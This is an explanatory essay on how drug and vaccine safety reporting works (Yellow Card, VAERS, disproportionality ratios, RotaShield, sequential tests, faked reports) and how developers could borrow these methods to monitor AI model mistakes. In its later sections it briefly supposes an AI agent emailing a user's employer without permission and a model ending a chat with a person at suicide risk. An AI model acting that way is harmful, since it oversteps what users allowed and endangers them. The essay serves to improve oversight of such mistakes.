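Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964 to find rare harms from medicines through voluntary reports. Only doctors could report at first. Other health workers joined later, and patients and carers have been able to report since 2005, according to *Testing Treatments*. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which runs the scheme, received about 40,000 reports a year before the pandemic. In 2021 it received 425,000 reports for COVID-19 vaccines and about 64,000 others, according to MHRA's *Overview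 of Signal Detection and Disproportionality*.

The health minister Zubir Ahmed told Parliament in March that almost all British general practices can now send a Yellow Card from their own computer systems (Ahmed (2026), in *Heart Diseases*). Since April 2026, people with a Yellow Card account have needed a second form of identification to log in, but MHRA's *Yellow Card system enhancements* says that anyone can still report as a guest. The scheme also covers medical devices that use AI. MHRA (2026) describes reporting rates for these devices as low and has made detecting AI-related harm the subject of this year's student essay competition.

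The United States has separate systems for vaccines and drugs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) jointly run VAERS, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which accepts every report without judging whether the vaccine caused the harm. For drugs, the FDA used FAERS until March 11, 2026, when it moved the data to a new platform called AEMS. Before the move, the FDA processed about 6 million reports a year in seven databases covering all kinds of products. It now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly.

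AEMS displays VAERS data, but the FDA and the CDC still manage VAERS together, so CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* overstates the change for vaccines. In October, the US health department announced plans to improve VAERS, including letting people report from a phone and paying doctors for reports of suspected vaccine injuries. In CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, the physician Jake Scott welcomes easier reporting but objects that the payments would reward doctors for blaming a vaccine without anyone checking whether they were right. Payments would also make it harder to compare reports from before and after they began.

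### One report, from submission to decision

Suppose a pharmacist reports that a 58-year-old man's liver failed three weeks after he started taking drug X. A valid report needs only an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a reaction and a suspect product (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022, *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance*). The pharmacist doesn't have to prove that the drug was responsible. Staff may write back for missing details, such as test results or the other medicines the man was taking.

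They also have to check for duplicates. The man's hospital doctor, his daughter and the drug's manufacturer may each report the same case, and three reports of one liver failure could look like the beginning of a pattern. FDA reviewers have mostly found duplicates by hand. In *Trust but Verify*, Ball, Talal and colleagues describe software that finds them by comparing the written accounts as well as the standard fields on the form. Reviewers accepted this tool fairly readily because they could easily check whether two reports described the same patient.

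Staff next code each report, which means assigning standard terms to what the reporter described. One reporter may write "his liver gave out" and another "acute hepatic failure", and a computer can count them together only if both get the same term. Regulators use a shared dictionary of terms called MedDRA. Coding can also hide a problem by splitting similar cases between terms. If half the people reporting liver failure mention only yellow skin, and staff code those cases as jaundice, the count for liver failure will be half as large.

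A reviewer then judges how likely it is that the drug caused the reaction. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), which runs the World Health Organization's drug safety database, helped develop a widely used set of categories:

| Category | Roughly what it requires |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, improvement after stopping the drug, and a return of the reaction on a second exposure if one is necessary |
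| Probable | Reasonable timing, another cause unlikely, improvement after stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another illness or drug could explain it |
| Unlikely | Timing that makes a link improbable, and another plausible explanation |
| Conditional | More information needed, and on its way |
| Unassessable | Too little information, or contradictory information that nobody can check |

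The *Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale* replaces this overall impression with points for the answers to ten questions. Other people have had liver failure on drug X (+1), the man fell ill after taking it (+2), he improved when he stopped (+1), blood tests confirmed the damage (+1), and his doctors found no other cause (+2). His total is 7, which is "probable" (5 to 8). If he had also been drinking heavily, the last answer would score −1 instead of +2, and the total would fall to 4, which is only "possible". A score of 9 or more, meaning "definite", is hard to reach without giving the patient the drug again, which would be reckless after liver failure.

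These are the two most widely used methods, but neither has been validated, according to *Comparison of agreement and rational uses of the WHO and Naranjo*. Experts also disagree. In an FDA study that Ball and colleagues describe, three experts judged whether drugs had caused the reactions in a set of reports. Even after the researchers combined the answers into two groups, "at least possible" and "unlikely or unassessable", all three agreed on only 61% of the reports.

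For this reason, regulators rarely act on a single report. Each week, the MHRA's software scores every combination of drug and reaction in the database, and specialists examine the ones that stand out. They also consider published studies, medical records and data from other countries. If they conclude that the drug is responsible, the MHRA's response can range from adding a warning to the leaflet to, rarely, taking the drug off the market, according to its *Guidance on adverse drug reactions*.

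### Finding unusual combinations

Regulators usually don't know how many people have taken a drug, so they can't calculate how often it causes liver failure. They can still check whether liver failure makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug. This is called disproportionality analysis. Here are invented figures for drug X:

| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
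|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 12 (a) | 188 (b) | 200 |
| All other drugs | 300 (c) | 29,700 (d) | 30,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two shares:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (12 / 200) / (300 / 30,000) = 6% / 1% = 6

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead, which means dividing the liver failure reports by the other reports and not by the total:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (12 / 188) / (300 / 29,700) ≈ 6.3

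The two ratios are close here because liver failure accounts for a small share of the reports in both rows. Neither means that drug X makes liver failure six times as likely. If a drug had hardly any minor side effects, serious ones would make up a large share of its reports even if they were very rare.

Small numbers make these ratios unreliable. Suppose chance would produce 0.02 reports of some combination, and one arrives. The observed number is 50 times the expected number, but a single coincidence or coding error could explain it. Another combination with 100 reports, where chance would produce 20, has a ratio of only 5 but is far stronger evidence.

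Bayesian methods handle this by first assuming that most drugs have nothing to do with most reactions, so most true ratios are near 1. They then move each estimate away from 1 only as far as the data justify. UMC uses a simple version that adds half a report to both the observed and the expected number. This shrinks the ratio of 50 to 1.5 / 0.52, or about 2.9. The ratio of 5 hardly changes, at 100.5 / 20.5, or about 4.9, so the combination with more reports now ranks higher.

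The MHRA and the FDA use a more elaborate method, the empirical Bayes geometric mean. They use the database itself to estimate how strongly to shrink each ratio. For established medicines, the MHRA looks for serious reactions with at least three reports, a shrunken ratio of at least 2.5 and a lower bound on that ratio of at least 1.8. Statistical filtering removes about 85% of the drug-reaction combinations.

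Shrinkage can also delay the discovery of a real danger, because it gives the first few reports little weight. The MHRA partly avoids this by selecting some reports whatever their score, including those about deaths and children. According to its guidance, staff assess every report about new medicines under additional monitoring, since even one might be important. The same approach would be sensible for a new AI model, at least for the most serious complaints.

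### How one reaction can hide another

Suppose a television program claims that drug X causes headaches, and 1,800 people then report one, bringing the drug's total to 2,000 reports. The 12 cases of liver failure are still there, but their share of the reports has fallen from 6% to 0.6%, and the PRR from 6 to 0.6. Because of this effect, called masking, an analyst who looked only at the ratio would think that drug X had less of a liver problem than other drugs.

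Reports about a different drug can have the same effect. If lawsuits over drug Y brought in 3,000 reports of liver failure, liver failure's share of the reports for all other drugs would rise to 3,300 out of 33,000, or 10%. The PRR for drug X would again be 0.6. Analysts can undo both kinds of masking by removing the reports that caused it and recalculating the ratio, but they have to suspect masking first.

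Britain received a flood of reports about the COVID-19 vaccines. The MHRA already analyzed vaccines separately from medicines because reactions such as a sore arm are so common among vaccine reports. During the pandemic, it also calculated the vaccine ratios against two backgrounds, one with only vaccine reports and one that also included reports about medicines.

The choice of formula can matter just as much when one product makes up a large share of the reports. In a training example from the MHRA, a database has 100 reports, of which 20 concern paracetamol and 10 concern a form of muscle breakdown. If the two were unrelated, we would expect 2 of the 10 muscle breakdown reports to involve paracetamol. In fact 8 do, so the ratio of observed to expected reports is 4. The PRR for the same data is 16, because it compares the paracetamol reports with only the other 80 reports, of which 2 concern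 muscle breakdown.

### RotaShield and the expected number of cases

If regulators know roughly how many people received a vaccine, they can estimate how many would have fallen ill anyway within a set time after each dose:

expected cases = doses × normal yearly rate × (days counted after each dose / 365)

RotaShield shows both how useful and how misleading this comparison can be. It was the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants, and American doctors began using it in the autumn of 1998. In trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants in the comparison group had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but it gave officials a reason to watch for the problem.

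By July 7, 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield. The CDC published them on July 16 and recommended postponing further doses while it investigated.

Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by June 1. Before the vaccine, about 51 in every 100,000 infants needed hospital treatment for intussusception each year. At that rate, about 1,500,000 × 0.00051 × 7/365 ≈ 15 cases would occur by chance within a week of a dose. VAERS had received reports of only 11 cases that began within a week of vaccination in infants vaccinated before June 1.

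Only 11 cases were reported when 15 were expected by chance, but this did not show that the vaccine was harmless, because other cases may have gone unreported. If doctors had reported a third of the cases, there would have been 33, more than twice the expected number. The timing was also suspicious, since 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, but it was not conclusive because doctors are more likely to suspect a vaccine when the illness follows within days.

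Researchers confirmed the risk with studies that did not depend on who chose to report. The CDC searched hospital records in 19 states and compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 similar infants who had not. The risk was about 22 times higher than normal in the 3 to 14 days after a first dose. That amounted to roughly one extra case for every 5,000 to 10,000 vaccinated infants, so the trials would have included only one or two extra cases. Early results were available by October 1999, when the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine. The full study appeared in 2001.

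The 15 reports justified a pause, but they could not show whether the vaccine caused one extra case in 5,000 infants or none. If the CDC had waited for the reports to exceed the expected number, many more infants would have received the vaccine.

### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine and rare clots

The FDA authorized Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine on February 27, 2021. By April 13, Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses. That day, the FDA and the CDC recommended a pause after receiving reports of six women, aged 18 to 48, with clots in the veins that drain blood from the brain. The women fell ill 6 to 13 days after vaccination, and one died.

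Such clots are rare, and estimates of their normal rate vary widely. At a rate of 1 per 100,000 people a year, about 2.6 cases would occur by chance in the two weeks after 6.8 million doses. If every case was reported, the probability of six or more reports would be about 5%. Regulators who monitor dozens of illnesses would see many excesses of that size by coincidence.

But all six women also had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. Low platelets usually cause bleeding, and before the pandemic only about 8% of patients with clots in these veins had a low count. Counting only cases with both problems turned an unremarkable excess into a very strong signal, because the expected number was about 0.2 and the chance of six or more was around one in ten million.

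Analysts can fool themselves if they choose the definition after looking at the cases. Almost any small group of patients has something unusual in common, so a definition chosen this way makes the calculation exaggerate how surprising the cases are. Here the combination was already of interest, because European regulators had concluded on April 7 that the AstraZeneca vaccine, which works in a similar way, could cause the same rare condition.

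During the pause, doctors looked for more cases, and CDC reviewers checked them against medical records. By April 21 they had confirmed 15 cases, all in women, among nearly 8 million doses. The rate was about 7 per million doses in women under 50 and 0.9 per million in older women. Officials lifted the pause on April 23 and added a warning. The pause had also given them time to tell doctors that heparin, a standard treatment for clots, could make this condition worse.

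Further evidence supported a link between the Johnson & Johnson vaccine and the clots. Of the first 12 patients whose cases CDC researchers described in detail, 11 were tested for antibodies that can activate platelets and cause clots, and all 11 had them. By the end of August, reviewers had confirmed 54 cases among 14.1 million Johnson & Johnson doses, or 3.8 per million, but only 3 among 351 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. Publicity had probably made doctors more likely to report clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, but to explain the whole difference, it would have had to make them more than 400 times as likely to do so.

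The CDC recommended the other vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's in December 2021, and the FDA restricted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine's use in May 2022. VAERS remained the main source of cases throughout. The cases were convincing because of the medical records, antibody tests, dose counts and comparison with other vaccines, none of which a voluntary report supplies by itself.

### What AI developers can borrow

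An AI developer usually knows exactly how many conversations each model has had. If it suspects that a new model wrongly closes chats about fiction, it can count the chats about fiction and how many of them the model closed. It doesn't need a PRR, which people use when they don't have those counts.

Outsiders lack usage figures. Abraham and colleagues could check their method on self-driving cars only because California requires companies to report collisions and the miles they drive. For most AI products, a public database would have to rely on disproportionality. If 9 of 60 complaints about a new model concerned fiction, compared with 20 of 1,000 complaints about other models, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) would be 7.5. That would be a good reason to ask the developer for its usage figures, but it would not show that the new model closed more chats, because novelists might have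 been the first to try it.

Cause is also easier to establish for Claude's actions than for drug injuries. A patient's liver might have failed without the drug, whereas the log records whether Claude closed the chat. Reviewers still have to judge whether closing it was a mistake, and they may disagree, as the FDA's experts did. But they can read the whole conversation, while drug reviewers often have only a short account that lacks important details.

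Developers can even repeat the exposure, which would be reckless with a patient. They can give the same model the same conversation 1,000 times and count how often it ends the chat. If it ends the chat 30 times, the mistake is reproducible, and engineers can test whether a fix works. If it never does, the original failure may still have been real, because it may have depended on a server fault or a file that no longer exists.

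Speed is a bigger problem. About ten months passed between the first use of RotaShield and the CDC's warning, and the vaccine stayed the same during that time. A developer may change a model or its instructions several times in that period. Combining reports from all the versions gives larger numbers but could hide a fault that lasted only two weeks, while separating them leaves fewer reports for each version. The developer needs to record the exact version and instructions behind every action so that it can group the reports either way.

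AI companies also have no agreed equivalent of MedDRA. One company might file a closed chat under "refusals", another under "enforcement" and a third under "technical problems". Drug regulators can pool cases from many countries when a reaction is too rare for any one regulator to see a pattern. To do the same for similar models, AI companies would first have to agree on what to call each kind of mistake and how to decide whether it had occurred.

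Finally, both vaccine investigations compared people who had received the vaccine with people who had received a different one or none. If a developer moves every user to a new model on the same day, no users remain on the old model for comparison. The developer can compare the weeks before and after the switch, but publicity or the mix of users may have changed at the same time.

A gradual release avoids this. Suppose the developer randomly assigns users to the old or the new model until each has had 10 million conversations, and the old model misfires in 2 conversations per million while the new one misfires in 4. On average, there will be 20 misfires with the old model and 40 with the new one. If experts review every conversation that either model ended, they will probably detect a difference that large. If the developer relies on user reports instead, and users report 10% of misfires,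 it can expect 2 reports about the old model and 4 about the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

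## When do accumulating reports justify an alarm?

Reports justify an alarm when chance no longer explains them well, or when a single confirmed case is serious enough by itself. Ruling out chance is harder than it looks, because a developer will want to check the reports every day as new ones arrive.

### Why daily checks produce false alarms

An ordinary significance test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If that probability is below 5%, analysts usually call the result significant. A developer that runs the test once, on a number of reports it chose in advance, will raise a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing is wrong.

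A developer that repeats the test as reports come in is more likely to raise a false alarm, because it will do so the first time a random surplus of reports is large enough. Testing at two evenly spaced points instead of one raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 8%, and testing at ten raises it to about 19%. If the developer never stopped testing, it would be certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

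Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, simulated 1,000 surveys in which the factor they tested had no effect. They ran an ordinary significance test after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. In about 35% of the surveys, at least one of these 241 tests was significant. Companies have the same problem when they compare two versions of a website and watch the results live. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, call the usual statistics "wholly unreliable" then.

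Sequential tests solve this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole period instead of at each check. In the simulated surveys, one such test kept false alarms below 5%. Sequential tests use a stricter threshold, so they can miss a weak effect that a single ordinary test on the same data would detect. But they can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In other simulations by Molitor and colleagues, with a real, moderate effect, stopping early often saved more than a quarter of the planned sample on average.

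### Does one group send too many reports?

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test that uses reports from the public to detect whether a system, such as a bank's lending software, harms some groups more than others. The test looks for evidence that a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of the system's users, where β is a chosen factor. If a group makes up 10% of users and β is 1.75, the test looks for evidence that the group sends more than 17.5% of the reports. Unlike the disproportionality ratios used for drugs, this test requires knowing each group's share of users.

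A group can send too many reports because it suffers more harm or because it reports more readily. To separate the two, divide all the reports from a group, true or false, by the number of real harms it suffered. This gives its reports per harm. Then:

group's share of reports / group's share of users = (group's harm rate / average harm rate) × (group's reports per harm / average reports per harm)

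The first factor on the right is the group's relative risk. If the left side is at least β, and the group sends at most b times the average number of reports per harm, the relative risk must be at least β/b. For example, if the test establishes a β of 1.75, and no group sends more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm, the group's relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4. This means the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than average.

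The reports don't reveal b, so the developer has to assume a value or estimate it from other evidence, such as an audit.

### A running bet against chance

One version of the test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis that the group's share of reports is at most β times its share of users. If Portuguese chats make up 4% of the chats that Claude ends, and the developer sets β to 2, the null hypothesis is that at most 8% of reports concern Portuguese chats.

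The developer starts with an imaginary dollar. Before each report arrives, the developer bets part of this money that the report will concern a Portuguese chat. With the largest bet the test allows, a Portuguese report multiplies the money by 1.92 and any other report multiplies it by 0.92. If exactly 8% of reports are Portuguese, the developer breaks even on average, because 0.08 × 1.92 + 0.92 × 0.92 = 1. If fewer are, the developer loses money on average.

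A gambler who makes only fair or losing bets, and can't borrow, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. So if the developer's money reaches $20, either the null hypothesis is false or an event with at most a 5% chance has occurred. The developer can check after every report, because the 5% covers all the checks together. A fixed rule adjusts the size of each bet according to the earlier reports, so that the money grows quickly if the group is over-represented.

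Watching many groups creates more opportunities for a false alarm, so Dai and colleagues divide its permitted probability by the number of groups (a Bonferroni correction). If the developer watches 20 languages and accepts a 5% chance of at least one false alarm, each language is allowed a 0.25% chance, and the money must reach $400 instead of $20. If 12% of reports really concern Portuguese chats, well-chosen bets would reach $20 after about 310 reports on average and $400 after about 630, so watching 20 languages instead of one only about doubles the wait.

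The groups can also be batches or versions of a product instead of people. The researchers suggest testing whether one batch of a medicine was badly made, and a chatbot developer could test each version of a model the same way.

### The myocarditis experiment

Dai and colleagues tried their method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The mRNA vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis, mainly in young men. The researchers took the VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis in order of arrival and divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex. They accepted a 10% chance of any false alarm (α = 0.1).

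The researchers set β to 2 because they assumed that people without myocarditis in any group would report it at no more than twice the average reporting rate of all vaccinated people. Under that assumption, false reports alone could not push a group past the threshold. They also tried higher values, and compared the betting test with two tests that count each group's reports. The strict count test guarantees the 10% limit for any number of reports. The approximate one is reliable only for large numbers, so they ignored any alarm before the 25th report.

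In every case, the first group to trigger an alarm was men aged 18 to 29:

| Test | Reports needed at β = 2 | Reports needed at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate count | 34 (February 22, 2021) | 70 (March 30) |
| Betting | 61 (March 23) | 80 (April 5) |
| Strict count | 69 (March 28) | 111 (April 20) |

Officials took longer to reach a similar conclusion. CDC's *COVID-19 VaST Work Group Report* (May 17, 2021) noted that the cases were mostly in adolescents and young adults, and more often in males, but found no more cases than expected. A week later, the group reported that VAERS had more cases than expected among people aged 16 to 24 after their second dose. The alarms at β = 2 would have come two to three months before that.

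The comparison overstates the test's performance because the researchers chose myocarditis with hindsight. They suggest that doctors' published case reports from early 2021 could have prompted someone to look at it. Without such a hint, an analyst might have had to watch 1,000 possible side effects in all 29 groups. The Bonferroni correction would then have raised the betting test's threshold from $290 to $290,000, and the test would have needed roughly 135 reports instead of 61. The alarm would have come in late April or early May, which is still useful but much less impressive.

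The reports may also have become available later than the table implies. A US government memo describes a February 23 search of VAERS that found only 27 cases of myocarditis or pericarditis, a related inflammation. The search may have been narrower, or staff may not yet have processed some of the 34 reports.

The officials were also asking whether the vaccine was causing the cases. Young men get myocarditis more often than most people even without a vaccine, so their large share of the reports did not by itself show that it was. This is less of a problem with chats that Claude ends, because the system causes every mistaken ending.

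A second experiment, on mortgages, suggests that smaller differences take far longer to find. The researchers used real data on refused applications and simulated who would complain. They defined harm as being refused despite healthy finances. With β at 1.2, the betting test needed an average of about 400 to 640 reports, depending on who complained, and with β at 1.8 it needed about 4,600 to 16,000. The alarm came sooner when applicants with poor finances complained most, but the group it identified had suffered less of this harm, so a quick alarm can be a sign of misleading reports.

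### Portuguese chats

Suppose Portuguese chats make up 4% of firings and 12% of reports, so their share of reports is 3 times their share of firings. If the developer has enough reports to establish that ratio, and Portuguese users send at most 1.5 times the average number of reports per misfire, then Portuguese firings are at least 3 / 1.5 = 2 times as likely as the average firing to be misfires.

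Justifying an alarm may take many reports. If 6 of 50 reports concern Portuguese chats, the 95% confidence interval for their true share runs from about 4.5% to 24%, so the ratio could be barely above 1. With 60 of 500, the interval is about 9% to 15%, and the ratio is probably at least 2.3. The relative risk would then be at least about 1.5. These intervals are for a single check, and a developer that checks repeatedly needs wider ones.

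The result also depends on whether reports are compared with the conversations Claude ends or with all conversations. If Portuguese conversations are 4% of those Claude ends but only 2% of the total, their share of reports is 6 times their share of all conversations. Under the same limit on reports per mistaken ending, a Portuguese conversation is at least four times as likely as average to be ended by mistake, partly because Claude ends Portuguese conversations more often.

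The limit of 1.5 is the weakest part of the argument, because reports per misfire include false reports. In the earlier example, only 10 of 304 complaints were true. Suppose Portuguese users are no more likely than others to suffer a misfire, but complain about correct endings twice as often because nobody has translated the rules. They would account for 4% of the firings but about 7.6% of the complaints, a ratio of 1.9, which is above the limit. The developer could avoid this by checking each complaint against the transcript and running the test only on confirmed misfires. The limit would then need to cover only differences in how readily users report real mistakes.

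### When misfires rise in every group

Suppose an update doubles misfires in every language. Portuguese chats still make up the same share of reports, so a test that compares shares can't detect the change. The developer needs to compare the number of reports with the number it would normally expect.

The CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink, which monitors vaccines through medical records, made one such test popular. It is the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. If c is the number of cases so far and μ is the number expected, the test calculates a score whenever c is above μ:

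score = (μ − c) + c × ln(c / μ)

The score measures how much better the cases fit a raised rate than the normal rate. The developer decides in advance how long to watch and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

Suppose a developer normally confirms 10 reports of misfires a month and watches a new model for two months, so it expects 20. It requires at least three reports before any alarm. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2017) gives a threshold of about 3.29 for a 5% chance of a false alarm over the two months. If misfires have doubled, the developer might have 10 reports after 15 days, when it expected 5. The score is then 1.9, which is below the threshold. After 27 days, with 18 reports against 9 expected, the score is 3.5, and the developer raises the alarm. The test would detect 94% of such doublings,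 after about 20 days on average, and almost every tripling, after about eight days on average.

The minimum of three reports prevents very early alarms. Without it, a single report in the first 43 minutes would trigger one. Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring at least three or four cases can make alarms faster on average and detect more real problems, because the threshold for later alarms can then be lower.

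These figures depend on counting confirmed reports. If misfires doubled from 200 to 400 among 10,000 endings, total complaints would rise only from 304 to 308, because almost all of them are false. Chance typically moves the monthly total by about 17.

MaxSPRT works best when it starts at a model's launch, because it adds up everything since the start. After a normal year with 120 reports, a month with 20 reports instead of the usual 10 would give a score of only 0.4. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better for detecting a change that could come at any time. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and hospitals have since adapted it to monitor their results, as *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes.

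A developer that normally confirms 2.5 reports a week could keep a running total, called a CUSUM, by adding each week's reports and subtracting 3.5, a number between the normal rate and double that rate. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero, so quiet months don't hide a later rise. If the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 6, weekly counts of 2, 3, 6, 5 and 6 would give totals of 0, 0, 2.5, 4 and 6.5, triggering the alarm in the fifth week. A CUSUM that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm. Setting a higher limit makes false alarms rarer, but the developer will then take longer to detect real increases.

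*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applied MaxSPRT month by month to insurance records covering more than 43 million vaccinated people. The test would have raised alarms about myocarditis and severe allergic reactions before Korean regulators acted. It raised none about colonic diverticulitis, a bowel condition included as a check because vaccines are not known to cause it. This study was also retrospective, and insurance records, unlike user reports, don't depend on anyone choosing to report.

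### How publicity breaks the tests

Sequential tests limit false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by a change in who reports. Suppose a Portuguese newspaper writes about ended chats, and Portuguese users now send four times the average number of reports per misfire. A ratio of 3 could then mean that Portuguese firings are 25% less likely than average to be misfires. MaxSPRT and CUSUM would treat the extra reports after the article as extra misfires, and more data would only make the developer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

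Korean reports of harm after HPV vaccination show why a sudden rise needs investigating. *Change Point Analysis for Detecting Vaccine Safety Signals* tested these voluntary reports for sharp increases. Regulators examined two of the suspected conditions, a heart-rate disorder and a chronic pain syndrome, and found little evidence linking either to the vaccine.

Complaints that reviewers reject provide a useful check, much like diverticulitis in the Korean study. If confirmed misfires double from 10 to 20 a month and rejected complaints also double, from 294 to 588, publicity is the more likely explanation. If rejected complaints stay near 294, misfires have probably increased. The check can fail if an article mainly prompts people with valid complaints to report them, for example by explaining the rules well.

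The expected number can also be wrong. Researchers building the Vaccine Safety Datalink tested their method on an old whooping cough vaccine known to cause more seizures than its replacement. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, the old vaccine looked safer, most likely because clinics had become better at recording seizures over the years. Similarly, if a developer made its feedback button more prominent, its new model would look worse than the old one even if it wasn't.

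Even an alarm from good records may be false. In the winter of 2022–23, the Datalink raised one about strokes in people aged 65 and over after Pfizer's updated COVID-19 booster. *COVID-19 mRNA bivalent booster vaccine safety* (Shimabukuro, 2023) reported 143 strokes in the three weeks after vaccination and 117 in the following three weeks. The estimated increase in risk had shrunk from 92% to 36% as data accumulated. When investigators compared people in the first three weeks after the booster with people who had not had it, the increase was 7% and could easily have been chance. Strokes seemed to have been unusually rare in the later weeks, which made the first three look worse. Other monitoring systems found no problem, and the CDC kept recommending the booster while it continued to investigate.

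### When one case is enough

Showing that something can happen does not require a statistical test. A single medical case rarely proves that a vaccine caused an illness, although *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse events* points out exceptions, such as a severe allergic reaction within 15 minutes of vaccination. An AI agent's log, however, often shows whether the agent did what was reported, such as emailing a user's employer without permission.

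Waiting for a pattern can also do harm. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake of this kind once a week, and 10% of the victims report it. The first report will arrive after ten weeks on average, and the third after thirty. A developer that waits for three reports instead of acting on the first lets about 20 more people suffer the same harm.

A single case should trigger action if it is severe, the developer has confirmed it in its own records, and nothing in place would prevent a repeat. Confirmation matters because a report may be mistaken or faked. If Claude ended a chat with someone at imminent risk of suicide, that would qualify, because Anthropic's rules forbid it and the next case could end in a death. Ending a harmless chat too early would not qualify, since the user can start another.

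Vaccine monitoring already treats severe cases as more urgent. In China, health workers must report most suspected vaccine reactions within 48 hours, but a death or severe disability within two hours, according to *Post-Marketing Safety Surveillance of HPV Vaccines in Anhui Province, China, 2017–2024*. The shorter deadline speeds up the investigation and doesn't require anyone to assume that the vaccine was to blame.

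The first response should be quick and easy to reverse. After the email to the employer, the developer could make the agent ask permission before messaging any new recipient. The developer could then search the logs for similar cases. Withdrawing the agent requires more evidence, because one case is weak evidence of how often the mistake happens.

Developers should set the rules for raising an alarm before reports arrive, because a company that chooses its threshold after seeing the complaints can always find a reason to wait for more. Dai and colleagues propose a way to collect individual reports about AI systems, and their definition requires that certain patterns lead to action.

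## How can reports be faked, and what limits the damage?

If a developer announces how many reports will trigger an investigation, people will know how many they would have to fake to start one. A fake is a report that its sender knows is false. Most false reports are probably honest mistakes, and nobody seems to have documented an organized campaign of fake reports about a model's actions. But vaccine monitoring, social media and software security have all had trouble with unreliable reports, some deliberately false.

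### Motives

If Claude rightly ends a chat after a string of insults, the user may falsely report that the chat closed for no reason, hoping the developer will make the model more tolerant. Organized groups may file false reports to embarrass a company, or to bury other people's complaints about a company they like. Others may want a refund or damages, and pranksters may only want to see what the form accepts.

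The motive for faking a report matters mainly because it affects which defense will work. Removing rewards discourages people who want money, but not people who want to insult Claude undisturbed.

An honest but mistaken report can look just like a fake one. The developer usually doesn't need to tell them apart, though, because the transcript shows what happened in the chat.

### Lawsuits and a green giant

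People suing over a vaccine, and their lawyers, can send reports to VAERS, the US vaccine reporting system. Goodman and Nordin (2006), in *Vaccine adverse event reporting system reporting source*, searched the system's public files for words that suggested a lawsuit. Excluding reports about the Lyme disease vaccine, they found 7 such reports in 2000 and 213 in 2002, according to a summary in *How vaccine litigation distorts the VAERS database* by Orac (2008), a surgeon who blogs under that pseudonym. In 2002, 35% of the reports about autism were linked to litigation, as were 87% of those about thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, not counting allergic reactions. Both shares had been zero a few years earlier. The true figures were probably higher, because the search missed some cases from the federal compensation program.

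Many of these parents may have sincerely believed that a vaccine had harmed their child, so a report linked to litigation isn't necessarily fake. Such reports still distort the trend, and an analyst who didn't know about the lawsuits could have mistaken a rise in legal activity for a rise in harm.

Lawsuits can distort the reports about a drug even more. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, studied US reports of osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue, outside the jaw. The HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil, the subject of mass lawsuits over bone and kidney damage, had a reporting odds ratio of 158. Lawyers had filed 84.5% of its 7,027 cases. When the researchers used only reports from health professionals, who had sent 148 of the cases, the ratio fell to 6.3. The ratio was also much lower in Canada (6.2), where lawyers had filed none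 of the osteonecrosis reports, and in Japan (10.5), though the Canadian figure rests on only three cases.

VAERS has also accepted made-up reports. In the early 2000s, the anesthesiologist James Laidler reported that a vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk, a green comic-book monster. He told Selby (2017), in *CDC accepts all manner of reported vaccination effects*, that staff contacted him about the report and deleted it only after he gave permission. A CDC spokeswoman confirmed that the story "is true". The blogger Kevin Leitch later repeated the test, according to Vice's *Anti Vaxxers Misuse Federal Data to Falsely Claim COVID Vaccines Are Dangerous*.

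Laidler filed a fake report to show that VAERS doesn't routinely verify reports, and it was so absurd that somebody noticed. If he had reported a headache, the report would probably still be in the database. One fake headache report does no harm, but a few hundred could make headaches look like a side effect of a vaccine.

### Mass flagging on social media

Social media companies rely on users to flag posts and accounts that break the rules, and organized groups have exploited this to silence people. In December 2021, Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam that targeted activists and other critics of the government. Its members had sent hundreds, sometimes thousands, of complaints against their targets. Some also ran fake accounts in a target's name and then reported the real account as the impostor.

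That last trick would fool a reviewer who checked only whether a second account existed. Similarly, someone who wanted to discredit Claude's chat-ending feature could provoke Claude into ending a chat and then complain about it.

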